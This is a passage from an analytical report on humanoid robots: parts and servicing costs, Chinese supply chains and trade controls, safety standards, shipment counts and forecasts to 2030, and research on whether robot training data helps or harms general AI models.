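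As parts get cheaper, servicing would eventually become the largest part of a robot's hardware cost. Agility spends about $15,000 a year servicing each robot, or $75,000 over five years. If the parts for each robot fell to $30,000, five years of servicing would cost two and a half times as much.

### China's supply chain and export controls

China built about 15,000 of the world's roughly 16,000 humanoids in 2025, according to Roland Berger. Its lead comes partly from having makers of motors, gearboxes, batteries and sensors close to the companies that assemble the robots. China had more than 140 humanoid makers that year, and its industrial robot output rose by 28%, according to official data reported in Global Times' *Morgan Stanley doubles China humanoid robot shipment forecast again*. China also became a net exporter of industrial robots for the first time that year.

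Governments may stop Western companies from buying Chinese parts. Roland Berger identifies 13 critical components that US rules on foreign technology could bar companies from buying from Chinese suppliers, and estimates that replacements would cost two to three times as much. If every part of its $11,000 robot tripled in price, the extra $22,000 would come to about 70 cents an hour over 31,000 working hours. A company could bear that cost more easily than a long wait for gearboxes. Many suppliers are still testing their parts and need at least one to two years to reach mass production, and some hesitate to invest before orders arrive.

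Magnets are another weak point. Compact electric motors usually contain rare-earth magnets, and China makes roughly 90% of the world's supply of these magnets. In April 2025, China began requiring export licences for several rare earths and for magnets containing them, and Elon Musk said the rules were affecting production of Tesla's Optimus humanoid. At 3 kilograms per robot, a million robots would need 3,000 tonnes of magnets, only about 1–2% of annual world output. Robot makers outside China therefore have more reason to worry about delayed licences than about a physical shortage.

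Tariffs affect the decision to buy a robot more than they affect its hourly cost. In September 2025, the US government opened an investigation into imported robots and industrial machinery that could lead to new tariffs. A 50% tariff on a $20,000 robot would add $10,000 to its price, but only $1.67 an hour over 6,000 working hours.

### How fast factories can grow

Announced capacity is a poor guide to output. Agility designed its factory in Salem, Oregon, to build 10,000 robots a year, but *Agility Robotics*, a profile of the company, puts the number deployed at about 100. Sankar calculates from the accounts that about $10 million of robots moved into the company's deployed fleet in 2025, which is fewer than 70 machines at $150,000 or more each. Tesla aimed to build at least 5,000 Optimus robots in 2025, while Roland Berger puts that year's output for all of North America at about 500.

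In June 2026, China's government launched a programme that aims to be able to deploy humanoids at a scale of 10,000 units by the end of the year, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). Xinhua also cautions that continuous factory work puts heavy demands on durability, cooling and component life.

If world output of humanoids doubled every year from 16,000 in 2025, factories would have built about a million by the end of 2030. iPhone sales more than doubled each year on average between Apple's 2007 financial year, when it sold 1.4 million, and 2012, when it sold 125 million. Electric car sales grew more slowly, from about 3 million in 2020 to 17 million in 2024, or 54% a year. Annual sales of industrial robots, by contrast, have stayed near 500,000 since 2021, according to Deloitte.

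A factory robot needs a suitable job, installation and often months of adjustment, whereas phones and cars were useful to almost every buyer on the first day. Robot production could therefore grow faster than demand. Levine told Patel that economies are very good at meeting demand when there is a lot of it. On that view, factories can probably grow fast enough if the robots are worth buying.

The robots also have to be financed. When Agility rents one out, it pays for the machine first and recovers the money over several years. Sankar calculates that Agility's largest order, for 1,000 robots, requires $150 million of hardware at launch costs. The customer signed for three years, but a robot needs five years to earn the amount assumed in Agility's model. Even at $30,000 each, a million rented robots would tie up $30 billion. Lenders will want evidence that the machines last and that customers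 renew.

### Working near people

Standard safety rules for industrial robots rely on being able to stop the machine. When a person steps too close to an ordinary robot arm, a safety system can cut its power and the brakes hold it in place, but a two-legged robot that loses power falls over. If the robot weighs 70 kilograms and its centre of mass is 90 centimetres up, the fall releases about as much energy as dropping a 10-kilogram toolbox from six metres.

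A study group of the engineering association IEEE (2025) pointed out that most existing standards assume robots that are fixed or stable without power. A proposal published by BSI, Britain's standards body, lists the gaps: the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that balance actively, the one for industrial robots does not cover the risks of moving around, and the one for personal care robots does not cover industrial sites.

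A new standard, ISO 25785-1, should fill part of the gap. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) had a committee draft under consultation by mid-2026. *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, by Novanta, a parts supplier in the working group, says work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, which points to publication around mid-2028. The draft covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it won't settle the rules for homes or shops. A second part, on how to install such robots safely for a particular job, is still to come.

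Europe plans to adopt the same text. Serbia's standards institute, ISS, links it to the EU's Machinery Regulation in its listing, *prSRPS EN ISO 25785-1:2026* (2026). The regulation is due to apply from January 2027, so robot makers will have to meet it before the standard that would help them show compliance is ready. They can still do their own risk assessments, but each customer and insurer may want to review these separately, which would slow large orders.

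China is preparing mandatory rules for humanoid robots. On 2 December 2026, its industry ministry announced a consultation on whether to start work on nine national standards, according to Xinhua's *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (2026). They include electrical safety, mechanical safety and ethical design. The ethics standard would require robots to identify themselves as robots while switched on, get the user's active consent before intimate physical contact and carry a tamper-proof identity code. The standards are still proposals, so makers have no tests to pass under them yet.

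Research offers limited help with certification. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies, most of which dealt with physical safety, such as avoiding collisions, while fewer addressed standards or cybersecurity. Agility still needs field evidence for its new model, Digit v5. eWeek reported that early units would reach customers in December 2026, with wider deployment after the company had gathered operating and safety data. EconoTimes' *Agility Robotics Starts Nasdaq Trading After $465 Million Raise* (2026) later gave 2027 as the date for initial customer access.

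It is also hard to certify a robot whose policy changes often. One solution is to put a separate, simpler controller between the policy and the motors, with fixed limits on speed and force. Developers can then update the policy without changing the part that inspectors approved. But if the limits halve a robot's speed near people, they double its cost per useful hour there. The limits also don't prevent every danger. A robot could stay within them and still place a hot pan within a child's reach.

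Roland Berger lists responsibility for physical errors by AI as unresolved. One company may build a robot's body, another may train its policy and a third may install it, and each can blame the others after an accident. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive clarifies some of this for products sold after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and can hold a maker responsible for defects that its later updates introduce. A company that sends a new policy to its whole fleet every week therefore takes on new legal risk with each update, which gives it a strong reason to test more and update less often.

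## Robots at work in late 2026 and forecasts for 2030

Robot makers shipped between 13,000 and 18,000 humanoids in 2025, by most counts, and more than that in the first half of 2026 alone. Smart Analytics Global, a market research firm, counted 19,100 in that half, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026). Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000, and IDC counted nearly 25,000, according to IT之家's *今年上半年全球人形机器人出货近2.5万台同比增长432.1%，中国独占1.9万台* (2026). Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 in the third quarter, according to 东方财富网's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). Its total for the first nine months is therefore more than 38,000.

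These numbers are still small compared with those for other robots. Factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, up from roughly half a million per year earlier in the decade, according to IFR's *Press Releases* (2026). Businesses also bought almost 250,000 professional service robots, 117,000 of them for transport and logistics. Makers sold about 50 of these older kinds of robot for every humanoid shipped that year.

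IDC's growth rate of 432% compares the first half of 2026 with the first half of 2025, when makers shipped only about 4,700 humanoids. Most of the 2025 total came in the second half, so shipments nearly doubled from that half to the first half of 2026, which is still very fast growth.

### Why the counts differ

The lowest count for 2025 comes from the IFR, which tracked humanoids for the first time and found about 7,000. Reuters' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026) explains that, under the IFR's definition, a humanoid must look like a person and operate autonomously in a place designed for people, but it doesn't need legs. The IFR leaves out consumer and military humanoids and classifies medical robots separately.

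The market research firm Omdia put 2025 humanoid robot shipments at about 13,000 (TechNode, 2026). Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* gives a figure of 16,000, but it counts installations instead of shipments. IDC's figure was about 18,000 (CGTN, 2026).

Firms also disagree about individual makers. Omdia first credited Unitree, a Chinese maker, with 4,200 humanoids in 2025. Unitree then announced that it had shipped more than 5,500. By June, Fortune (2026) was citing an Omdia figure of over 5,000. Outside counts therefore depend partly on what makers choose to publish, and they can change by about a fifth within months.

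The figures for the first half of 2026 show where most of the disagreement lies. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) gives IDC's counts for the two biggest makers. The last column is the remainder.

| Firm counting | All humanoids | AgiBot | Unitree | All other makers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAG | 19,100 | 8,400 | 5,900 | About 4,800 |
| Counterpoint | Over 22,000 | 9,700 | Over 7,000 | Over 5,000 |
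| IDC | Nearly 25,000 | Over 8,600 | About 5,000 | About 11,000 |

IDC has the highest total despite having the lowest figure for Unitree, because it credits smaller makers with about twice as many robots as the other two firms do. One likely reason is that IDC includes small, cheap humanoids that Chinese companies sell online for children's education and companionship. Only 1,300 of the 5,200 humanoids that IDC credited to AgiBot in 2025 were full-size.

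### What the shipped robots do

According to SAG, industrial and commercial uses made up more than 70% of shipments in the first half of 2026, up from about 50% a year earlier. Counterpoint's figures seem to contradict this, with over 60% of shipments going to entertainment, research and data production, 19% to service and guidance, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to logistics. IDC's figures are close to Counterpoint's, with 69% going to research and education, performances and government data-collection centres, down from 83.8% in 2025.

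SAG and Counterpoint probably define "commercial" differently. Companies that rent out dancing robots or buy robots to record training data are commercial customers too. Counterpoint's service, manufacturing and logistics categories add up to 37%. SAG would reach 70% if it classed about half of the robots in Counterpoint's other categories as commercial. That is plausible, since China has a large rental market for robot performances. But SAG lists performance separately when it describes Unitree's customers, so the difference in definitions may not explain the whole gap.

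Counterpoint's and IDC's categories are more useful for judging how much work robots do, because they describe the robot's job rather than its buyer. Susanne Bieller, the IFR's secretary general, told Reuters that many of the humanoids sold in 2025 weren't doing productive work, because research institutions had bought them or companies were using them to generate data.

The service category in Counterpoint Research's *Chinese Enterprises Leading Global Commercialization Wave of Humanoid Robots* (2026) includes unmanned shops, tourism, reception desks and exhibition halls. A robot that fetches medicine in an unmanned pharmacy has to handle objects, while one that greets visitors may only talk and point. About 4,000 of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, including those in trials, went to physical work if that means only manufacturing and logistics.

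Robots in the other categories contribute little to a data flywheel. A rehearsed dance produces hardly any data on handling objects. Robots in data-collection centres produce plenty of it, but somebody has to pay for every hour, and the work has no other value. Data production supplied 22% of humanoid sales revenue in 2025, second only to entertainment at 26%. Part of the demand for robots is therefore demand for data to train robots. That demand could shrink if governments cut their funding, or if cheaper recordings by people with cameras prove good enough.

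Growth in the third quarter came mostly from robots that serve the public in parks, shops and other venues. AgiBot gained little from it. Its share of shipments fell from 43% in the first half to 28.8%, according to HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* (2026). That is about 4,600 of the quarter's 16,000 robots, slightly fewer than AgiBot shipped in an average quarter of the first half.

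### Deployments in factories and warehouses

The best-documented deployments are still small. Carmakers were among the first customers, but Bieller described their pilots as having "single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers of robots". *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Figure's humanoids loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts in 11 months at BMW's plant in South Carolina. Figure reported 1,250 hours of operation, which works out to about 72 parts an hour. Figure has since retired the robots, and BMW is testing a different company's humanoid in Leipzig.

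Agility's Digit moved about 25,000 totes for the parts maker Schaeffler with roughly 98% "operational accuracy". If that means the share of totes it handled correctly, it mishandled about 500. Employers who want to test Digit in their own buildings pay Agility about $500,000. That is enough to employ the $30.50-an-hour worker in Agility's comparison for more than 16,000 hours, so customers are paying mainly to find out whether the robot works.

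GXO, the logistics company that uses Digit in Georgia, also has one of the largest announced plans for humanoids. According to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026), Apptronik, an American robot maker, will test its Apollo humanoid in live warehouses from 2027, on jobs such as picking, packing and moving cases. The two companies will judge each job against agreed targets for productivity, safety and operations. If the robots meet the targets, GXO intends to deploy up to 1,000 over four years, starting in North America in late 2027. It will use them as a service instead of buying them.

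The headline number is therefore a maximum. The companies began working together in 2024, so even if the programme succeeds, it will have taken about three years to reach its first deployment under the new plan and at least six to reach 1,000 robots. GXO has more than 150,000 staff at roughly 1,000 sites, so 1,000 robots would be about one per site.

Chinese makers are moving faster. AgiBot has placed groups of its wheeled G2 robots on production lines for consumer electronics and car parts. UBTECH, whose customers are mostly in those industries, has raised its 2026 shipment target for its Walker S series from 2,000–3,000 to 5,000. It delivered only about 1,000 humanoids of all kinds in the first half, so it needs a much stronger second half, though it did rise to third place in the third quarter. If UBTECH meets its target, it will have shipped more humanoids for industrial work in 2026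 than the whole industry did in the first half of the year.

### Tesla's schedule

Tesla started building its Optimus humanoid on a production line in Fremont, California, in the third quarter of 2026. *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026) reports that the line's planned capacity is a million robots a year, and that Tesla eventually wants to build 10 million a year in Texas. Tesla has not disclosed production, order or revenue figures for Optimus. Musk told investors not to expect large-scale sales in 2027 and said Tesla would need at least another year to reach 20,000 robots a week.

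Tesla has delayed Optimus deliveries to late 2027 because of problems with the robot's hands, durability and AI, according to Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*. Optimus has about 10,000 parts, so production depends on whichever part is hardest to get. In December, Musk again gave late 2027 as the date for useful robots at scale but did not say how many, according to Hale (2026), in *Musk Says Optimus Will Be Built at Scale by Late 2027*.

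Tesla also plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots for its Optimus Academy, where they will practise tasks repeatedly. The upper figure would match the total number of humanoids AgiBot had built by September 2026. Production figures would include these robots even though none would be working for a customer. The academy is a sign that Tesla doesn't expect early customers to supply all the data it needs, so it is paying for practice first, as AgiBot did with its phone-packing robots.

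### Robots in homes

Home robots can reach customers before they can do the housework unaided. The Norwegian-American company 1X started taking orders for its Neo humanoid in October 2025, for $20,000 outright or $499 a month. For chores that Neo can't yet do, the owner can book a session in which a 1X employee controls it remotely and sees the room through its cameras.

Shipments of such robots are therefore a poor measure of autonomous work, but the arrangement may still be a good way to collect data. Each session records a real chore in a different home, and that kind of variety helps policies most. The customer's fee covers some of the cost, but at $20 an hour, ten hours of remote work a month would cost 1X $200 of the $499 monthly fee.

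SAG doesn't expect general-purpose household humanoids to reach a mass market within five years. That forecast is compatible with strong sales of small companion robots, which don't have to do chores.

### Revenue and valuations

Makers of robot bodies already have substantial sales. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) puts AgiBot's revenue at nearly 2 billion yuan (about $300 million) for the first half of 2026, compared with 1.05 billion for all of 2025. Unitree made 387 million yuan in profit on revenue of 1.817 billion in the first nine months. A company can make money from humanoids before they do much physical work because laboratories and entertainers also pay for them.

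Humanoid robots brought in about $740 million worldwide in the first half of the year. Their average price fell about 20% in a year, from around $37,000 to just under $30,000. Part of that drop may be due to smaller models taking a larger share of sales, so the price of a full-size robot may have fallen by less.

Investors value companies that make robot software much more highly. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence was in talks to raise at least $1 billion at a valuation of about $20 billion, up from $11.5 billion earlier in the year. *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (Dina, 2026) cites Bloomberg's sources, who said the company had no revenue. Its models run on commercial jobs, but the customers pay the firms that operate the machines. Its competitor Skild AI was valued at $14 billion in January and said in September that its annualised revenue had passed $100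 million.

If Physical Intelligence charged $1 for each hour a robot ran its software, and investors valued it at ten times its annual revenue, a $20 billion valuation would roughly require 2 billion robot-hours a year, or a million robots working 2,000 hours each. But a one-in-five chance of a $100 billion company would also be worth $20 billion, so investors don't have to expect that many robots by 2030. The valuation is therefore evidence that investors take the possibility of robot work on this scale seriously, but it is weak evidence about when it might happen.

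### How many humanoids by 2030?

Several forecasts made in 2026 range from 446,000 to 510,000 humanoids shipped in 2030. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) gave the highest of these in April. By September, IDC had raised its forecast to more than 750,000.

| Forecaster | Date | Shipments in 2026 | Shipments in 2030 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDC | April 2026 | Not given | Over 510,000 | IDC |
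| Morgan Stanley, China only | June 2026 | 50,000 | 446,000 | Global Times |
| SAG | August 2026 | Nearly 60,000 | 500,000 | TechRepublic |
| Bank of America | September 2026 | 90,000 | 1.2 million | Reuters |
| IDC | September 2026 | Not given | Over 750,000 | IT之家 |

Shipments must grow by about 70% a year to go from 60,000 in 2026 to 500,000 in 2030. At that rate, makers would ship roughly 102,000 robots in 2027, 173,000 in 2028 and 294,000 in 2029, for a five-year total of about 1.13 million. Bank of America's figures imply growth of 91% a year and a total of about 2.4 million robots over the same period.

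By Counterpoint's count, 2026 shipments will total about 54,000 robots if the fourth quarter only matches the third. That is slightly above Counterpoint's own forecast of 50,000 and close to SAG's. To reach Bank of America's forecast of 90,000, makers would have to ship about 52,000 robots in the fourth quarter, more than in the previous three combined. Unless the bank counts more kinds of robots, its 2026 forecast is almost certainly too high. Its 2030 forecast could still prove right, but shipments would have to grow faster after 2026 than its forecasts imply.

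Other forecasters expect slower growth. Berg Insight, a Swedish research firm, forecasts a rise from 16,000 humanoids in 2026 to 26 million in 2040, according to I-Connect007. At its growth rate of 63.7% a year, that increase would take 15 years rather than 14, so the 16,000 is probably the figure for 2025. If so, steady growth would bring the number to about 188,000 in 2030. Omdia expects about 2.6 million a year by 2035, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AgiBot gains lead in world humanoid robot uptrend* (2026).

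Trade restrictions could cut the American part of these totals. In July 2026, the US communications regulator stopped authorising new models of foreign-made mobile robots, though companies can still sell models it has already approved. IDC's *What Does the US Robotics Ban on Foreign Imports Really Mean?* (2026) estimates that, in the worst case, the US humanoid market in 2030 would be 58% smaller than otherwise. IDC doesn't expect American makers to reach mass production until the end of 2028, and they also depend on Chinese parts.

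The effect on the world total should be much smaller, because Chinese customers bought about 78% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, and IDC expects Chinese makers to sell more in Europe instead. ABI Research adds that import bans don't solve the industry's main problems. It finds that most robotics projects fail during integration, commissioning and scaling, after the customer has bought the machines.

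### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasters have recently underestimated how many humanoids companies would build. Omdia's *Global humanoid robot shipments to exceed 10,000 units by 2027* (July 2024) predicted shipments of 38,000 a year by 2030. By Omdia's count, shipments passed 10,000 in 2025, two years early. Counterpoint counted more humanoids in the first nine months of 2026 than Omdia had forecast for all of 2030.

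Omdia's forecast implied growth of 83% a year, but from a base of only about 1,000 robots in 2024, so one very strong year made it obsolete. ABI Research made a similar mistake, expecting makers to ship 1,000 humanoids in 2025 and 182,000 in 2030. Actual shipments in 2025 were at least seven times as high as it expected, even by the IFR's narrow definition.

Forecasts for the current year have also risen quickly. At the start of 2026, Morgan Stanley predicted that China would ship 14,000 humanoids that year. It later raised this to 28,000 and then, in June, to 50,000. These revisions are a good reason not to dismiss the forecasts of half a million or more for 2030, but they don't show that the new forecasts are still too low, because a firm just surprised by a boom can easily extrapolate it too far.

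Omdia greatly underestimated how many humanoids companies would buy, and it was wrong about who would buy them first. In 2024, it described car manufacturing as the main early use. But if shipments were split the same way through September as in the first half of 2026, factories and warehouses received about 7,000 of the year's first 38,000 humanoids. Shipments to factories and warehouses are therefore still far below what Omdia expected for 2030.

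Company targets, by contrast, have often been too optimistic. In July 2024, Musk said Tesla would have useful humanoids in low production for its own use in 2025 and hoped to have them in high production for other companies in 2026. The target for sales to other companies has since slipped to about the end of 2027. According to Fortune, Tesla and Figure each shipped at most a few hundred humanoids in 2025, far below Tesla's goal of at least 5,000.

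AgiBot also aimed for about 5,000 robots in 2025, and it met that target by shipping 5,168. It sold many of them to laboratories, entertainers and data centres, which can use a robot that isn't yet reliable enough for a factory. Tesla wants Optimus to do useful work first, which is harder. Its target of 20,000 robots a week, or about a million a year, is more than IDC expects the whole industry to ship in 2030, so either IDC's forecast is far too low or Tesla will miss its target by years.

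### Experts, crowds and sceptics

AI researchers have a mixed record in surveys of predicting when machines will master physical skills. In 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers when AI would reach various milestones. The median estimates were about six years for a machine to fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-shop employee, and about twelve years for a two-legged robot to beat the fastest human runners in a 5-kilometre race through a city.

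Robots have improved faster at running than at folding laundry. At the Beijing humanoid half marathon in April 2026, some robots ran faster than people, according to IDC, although only 38% of the teams used fully autonomous navigation. In 2025, three years after the median forecast date, robots were still much slower than a shop employee at folding varied laundry. Running involves little contact with objects, so progress in running is a poor guide to progress in manipulation.

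The wording of a survey question can also change the answer by decades. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. For the question of when every occupation would become fully automatable, the date was 2116. The two questions describe almost the same achievement, so neither date deserves much weight. The answers also predate the AI progress of 2026.

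In a well-known question on the forecasting platform Metaculus, forecasters predict when a general AI system will arrive. To qualify, the system must be able to assemble a complicated model car from instructions, but it must also have several non-physical skills. In 2025 the median forecast was in the early 2030s. A single system could meet the conditions without any company deploying robots at scale, so this forecast, like Levine's 2030 median for a household robot, is about a capability and gives little information about the size of the fleet.

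Gartner, a business research firm, predicts that through 2028 fewer than 100 companies will take humanoids past the experimental stage in supply chains or manufacturing, and fewer than 20 will use them in production. Its analyst Abdil Tunca calls the technology "immature". For now, Gartner expects wheeled robots built for a specific purpose to do better than humanoids in busy warehouses.

Gartner's forecast appears to conflict with SAG's path to 500,000, which implies about 173,000 shipments in 2028 alone. If 20 companies each ran 1,000 humanoids, that would be only 20,000. But both forecasts can be right if most of the robots go to shops, parks, schools and laboratories, or if a few companies buy tens of thousands each. Gartner would be clearly wrong if dozens of manufacturers were running humanoids in normal production by the end of 2028. The number of manufacturers doing so will be a more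 informative test of useful work than the year's shipment total.

Rodney Brooks is more sceptical still, and expects profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity to take more than ten years. He also predicted that makers would replace legs with wheels and still call the machines humanoids. The IFR's definition already allows this, and IDC expects wheeled humanoids to be among the fastest-growing types, at about 120% a year. Brooks could be right about human-like hands and legs even if the number of "humanoids" reaches half a million.

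Koetsier is more optimistic and expects humanoids to start doing "actual work" in 2027. IDC also reports that over 80% of users plan to use robots for jobs such as palletising, picking and loading machines within three years. They may not all follow through, though, and GXO's conditions show how much a buyer may want to see first.

### From robots shipped to work done

A forecast of shipments becomes a forecast of work only with several more assumptions. The work a fleet does, measured in full-time workers, is

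W = N × p × a × v × h / 2,000

N is the number of robots in use, p is the share of those robots with productive physical jobs, a is the share of working time without a person in control, v is speed relative to a person, and h is the hours each robot works in a year. A full-time worker works 2,000 hours a year.

The table applies this to 1.1 million robots, roughly the number makers would ship from 2026 to 2030 on SAG's path. It assumes all of them still work in 2030. The other values are illustrations, not forecasts.

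| Assumption | Cautious | Middle | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share with productive jobs | 30% | 60% | 80% |
| Time without a person in control | 70% | 90% | 98% |
| Speed compared with a person | 50% | 80% | 100% |
| Hours worked per year | 2,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| Autonomous robot-hours per year | 460 million | 2.4 billion | 5.2 billion |
| Equivalent full-time workers | 116,000 | 950,000 | 2.6 million |

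The same shipments can therefore produce 22 times as much work in one case as in another, while SAG's and Bank of America's forecasts differ by only a factor of about two. For the data flywheel and robot labour, reliability, speed and the kind of job matter much more than which shipment forecast is right.

About 3.6 billion people have jobs. Even in the optimistic case, robots would match the work of only 0.07% of them, and the whole fleet of 1.1 million would be one robot for every 3,300 workers. If half of the world's workers do mainly physical jobs, robots would have to match 18 million people to do 1% of that work. Humanoids would not come close to that by 2030 under any of these forecasts, but the fleet could pass 2 billion autonomous hours a year, about as many as a million robots would work on a normal human schedule.

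The fleet of late 2026 is much further from that level. Counterpoint counts about 54,000 humanoids shipped in 2025 and the first nine months of 2026. If 18% of them, or about 10,000, went to factories and warehouses, those robots would do the work of about 3,400 people, using the cautious values for speed, hours and human control. That work would have to grow 34-fold in about four years, or by about 140% a year, to reach even the cautious case for 2030.

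All these forecasts cover only humanoids, so they leave out arms and other machines that run learned software. If one in ten of the 600,000 industrial robots that factories install each year ran a learned policy, that would add 60,000 robots a year, about as many as humanoid makers will ship in 2026.

Some existing robots may not need replacing. Factories already have 5 million industrial robots, and Physical Intelligence's π0.7 has folded shirts on standard industrial arms. If owners added cameras and learned software to 5% of the installed robots, they would create a fleet of 250,000 without building new arms. That share may be too high, because many of the arms are in cages or do jobs that need no learning. Still, such upgrades could make the number of useful robots grow faster than the humanoid forecasts suggest, and shipment figures would not show the increase.

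## Whether robot data makes AI in general more capable

Even in the cautious case for 2030, a robot fleet would work about 460 million autonomous hours a year. In one day it could record more than the million or so hours in the largest collections of late 2026. Those recordings would speed up AI as a whole only if three things are true:

1. Working robots record something that text and ordinary video lack.
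2. Training on it gives a model a better grasp of physical cause and effect.
3. That grasp also improves the model's work on tasks without a robot, such as diagnosing a fault in a machine or planning an experiment.

Robots record data that other sources lack, including their own commands and mistakes. Some kinds of training on this data also improve a model's spatial judgement. But researchers have not shown that learning to move a robot makes a model better at mathematics, programming or reasoning about text.

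### What acting can teach

Acting can reveal causes that watching hides. Suppose people usually grip wet glasses tightly and dry ones loosely, and that glasses slip at these invented rates:

| Glass | Tight grip | Loose grip |
|---|---|---|
| Wet | 10% | 30% |
| Dry | 1% | 3% |

Suppose a tighter grip always makes a glass less likely to slip, but people grip 90% of wet glasses tightly and only 10% of dry ones. If they handle equal numbers of each, tight grips might slip 9.1% of the time and loose ones only 5.7%, because most of the tightly held glasses are wet. A model trained on video too blurry to show the water could wrongly learn that squeezing makes glasses slip. A robot that chose its grip at random would correctly find that tight grips slip less often, 5.5% of the time compared with 16.5% for loose ones.

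Few robot recordings have this advantage. In a teleoperated demonstration, a person chooses the grip for the same reasons as a person in a video, and the largest collections involve no robot. Only a robot's own attempts, especially varied ones, test predictions this way, and they are the scarcest kind of data. Text also contains the results of many experiments people have already run, so a model can learn from it that a firmer grip prevents slipping.

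Levine expects that experience of acting in the world will help a model learn from ordinary video, because having a job to do is "a really great focusing factor". As evidence, he pointed Patel to psychology experiments in which people miss things right in front of them that don't matter to their task.

One experiment supports him. *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) reports that policies learned little from recordings of people until their robot pretraining covered enough scenes, tasks and robot bodies. With that variety, adding human recordings nearly doubled performance in situations shown only in those recordings. So training on robot data can make video of people more useful, at least for controlling robots, which is all the experiment measured.

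Generalist goes much further, arguing that chatbots lack physical experience, which it considers an important part of intelligence, and that a machine can make sense of "all the knowledge on Wikipedia" only through such experience. The company offers no test of this. It trained GEN-1 from scratch on its own physical recordings and reported results only on robot tasks, so the results don't show whether the same recordings would help a model understand written knowledge.

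### Reasons to expect little

Training on images and video seems to have done little for reasoning about text, according to a Google DeepMind researcher whose view Patel relayed. The researcher, who works on video and audio models, thinks little carries over between them because text already represents the world at the level of ideas, while images and video are compressed pixels. Levine agreed that this was a long-running problem. He said researchers tried to build intelligent systems by predicting video before they tried it with text, but text produced useful general systems first.

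The objection also applies to robot data, which is mostly camera footage. Successive images are so alike that the footage contains little new information for its size. An hour of recordings from one of AgiBot's phone-packing robots takes up about 300,000 times as much storage space as the text a person could read in that hour.

Language models also reached major results in mathematics and software by 2026 without robot fleets, so physical experience is not necessary for those fields, although it could still be useful in others. More surprisingly, large language models had by then taken the top two places in Playground's ranking of robot policies. If intelligence depended on physical experience, robot control is where one would least expect these models to lead.

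Levine's explanation of a robot's short memory also suggests that the two kinds of skill are largely separate, though that wasn't his point. Patel was surprised that a robot with one second of memory could fold clothes for minutes. Levine cited Moravec's paradox, the observation that things people find easy, such as picking up a cup, are hard for machines, and vice versa. He said a well-practised movement needs little memory, while a hard mathematical problem requires keeping many pieces in mind. Training a model on recordings of folding would then exercise few of the abilities that a proof requires.

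### What action training does to a model's other skills

Researchers can test whether learning to control a robot affects a model's other abilities by giving it the same questions before and after the training. In *Bring Back Language to Actions*, Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues (2026) compared PaliGemma, a Google model that answers questions about images, with two Physical Intelligence robot-control policies built on it. In *TwinBrainVLA*, Yu, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained Alibaba's Qwen3-VL on robot recordings alone. In *Actions as Language*, Hancock, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested OpenVLA, an openly available policy, and their own model, VLM2VLA.

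| Original model | After action training | Test | Before | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma | π0-FAST | Questions about photos (VQAv2) | 53.8% | 9.9% | Aissi and colleagues |
| PaliGemma | π0.5 | Questions about photos (VQAv2) | 53.8% | 8.2% | Aissi and colleagues |
| Qwen3-VL | Copy trained only on robot data | Whether an object is in a photo (POPE) | 88.87% | 0.04% | Yu and colleagues |
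| Prismatic | OpenVLA | Reading text in photos (TextVQA) | 42.5% | 0% | Hancock and colleagues |
| Gemma 3 | VLM2VLA | Reading text in photos (TextVQA) | 68.9% | 64.9% | Hancock and colleagues |

Ordinary action training clearly does severe damage to the models, an effect researchers call catastrophic forgetting. But the near-zero scores exaggerate how much ability the models lost. POPE consists of yes-or-no questions, so guessing would score about 50%. A model that scores 0.04% has stopped giving valid answers, so its score doesn't show what it could still recognise.

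Hancock and colleagues avoided most of the damage by writing each movement as ordinary text, such as "move forward by 4.2 centimeters", and by training a small set of added weights instead of changing the whole model. A version trained the same way, but with movements coded as rare symbols, had similar scores, so the training method was probably what protected the model's knowledge. However, their model, VLM2VLA, typically took 6.1 seconds to produce each set of movements, and it could move the gripper but not rotate it.

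VLM2VLA is also a rare chance to look for gains from robot data, because the model kept its general skills. Compared with the original Gemma model, it scored higher on three of twelve tests and lower on nine. One of the three gains was in reading charts, which is very unlikely to have come from training on a robot arm in a toy kitchen. Its score fell from 50.6% to 43.3% on RealWorldQA, which tests basic spatial understanding in everyday photos and is where physical experience should have helped most.

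Developers usually try to preserve a model's general abilities by mixing general data into robot training, but this doesn't reliably work. Yu and colleagues used equal amounts of robot data and questions about images, and the model's general scores still collapsed. π0.5's developers also mixed in web data, but when Hancock and colleagues tested the model on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with pictures, it scored 24.0%, about the same as guessing. MolmoAct, another policy trained on a mixture, did much better on some tasks, correctly answering 58.7% of questions about scanned documents, compared with 4.6% for π0.5.

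The proportion of general data can't be the whole explanation. *Qwen-VLA* (2026) describes a robot model whose developers devoted only 3.4% of the training data to captions, text reading and general questions to limit forgetting. The size of the changes to the original weights and the order of the training data may matter as much as the mixture.

Aissi and colleagues repaired a model after the damage. They subtracted the original model's weights from the policy's and used a standard matrix method, singular value decomposition, to split the difference in each layer into separate directions. They then learned how much of each direction to keep:

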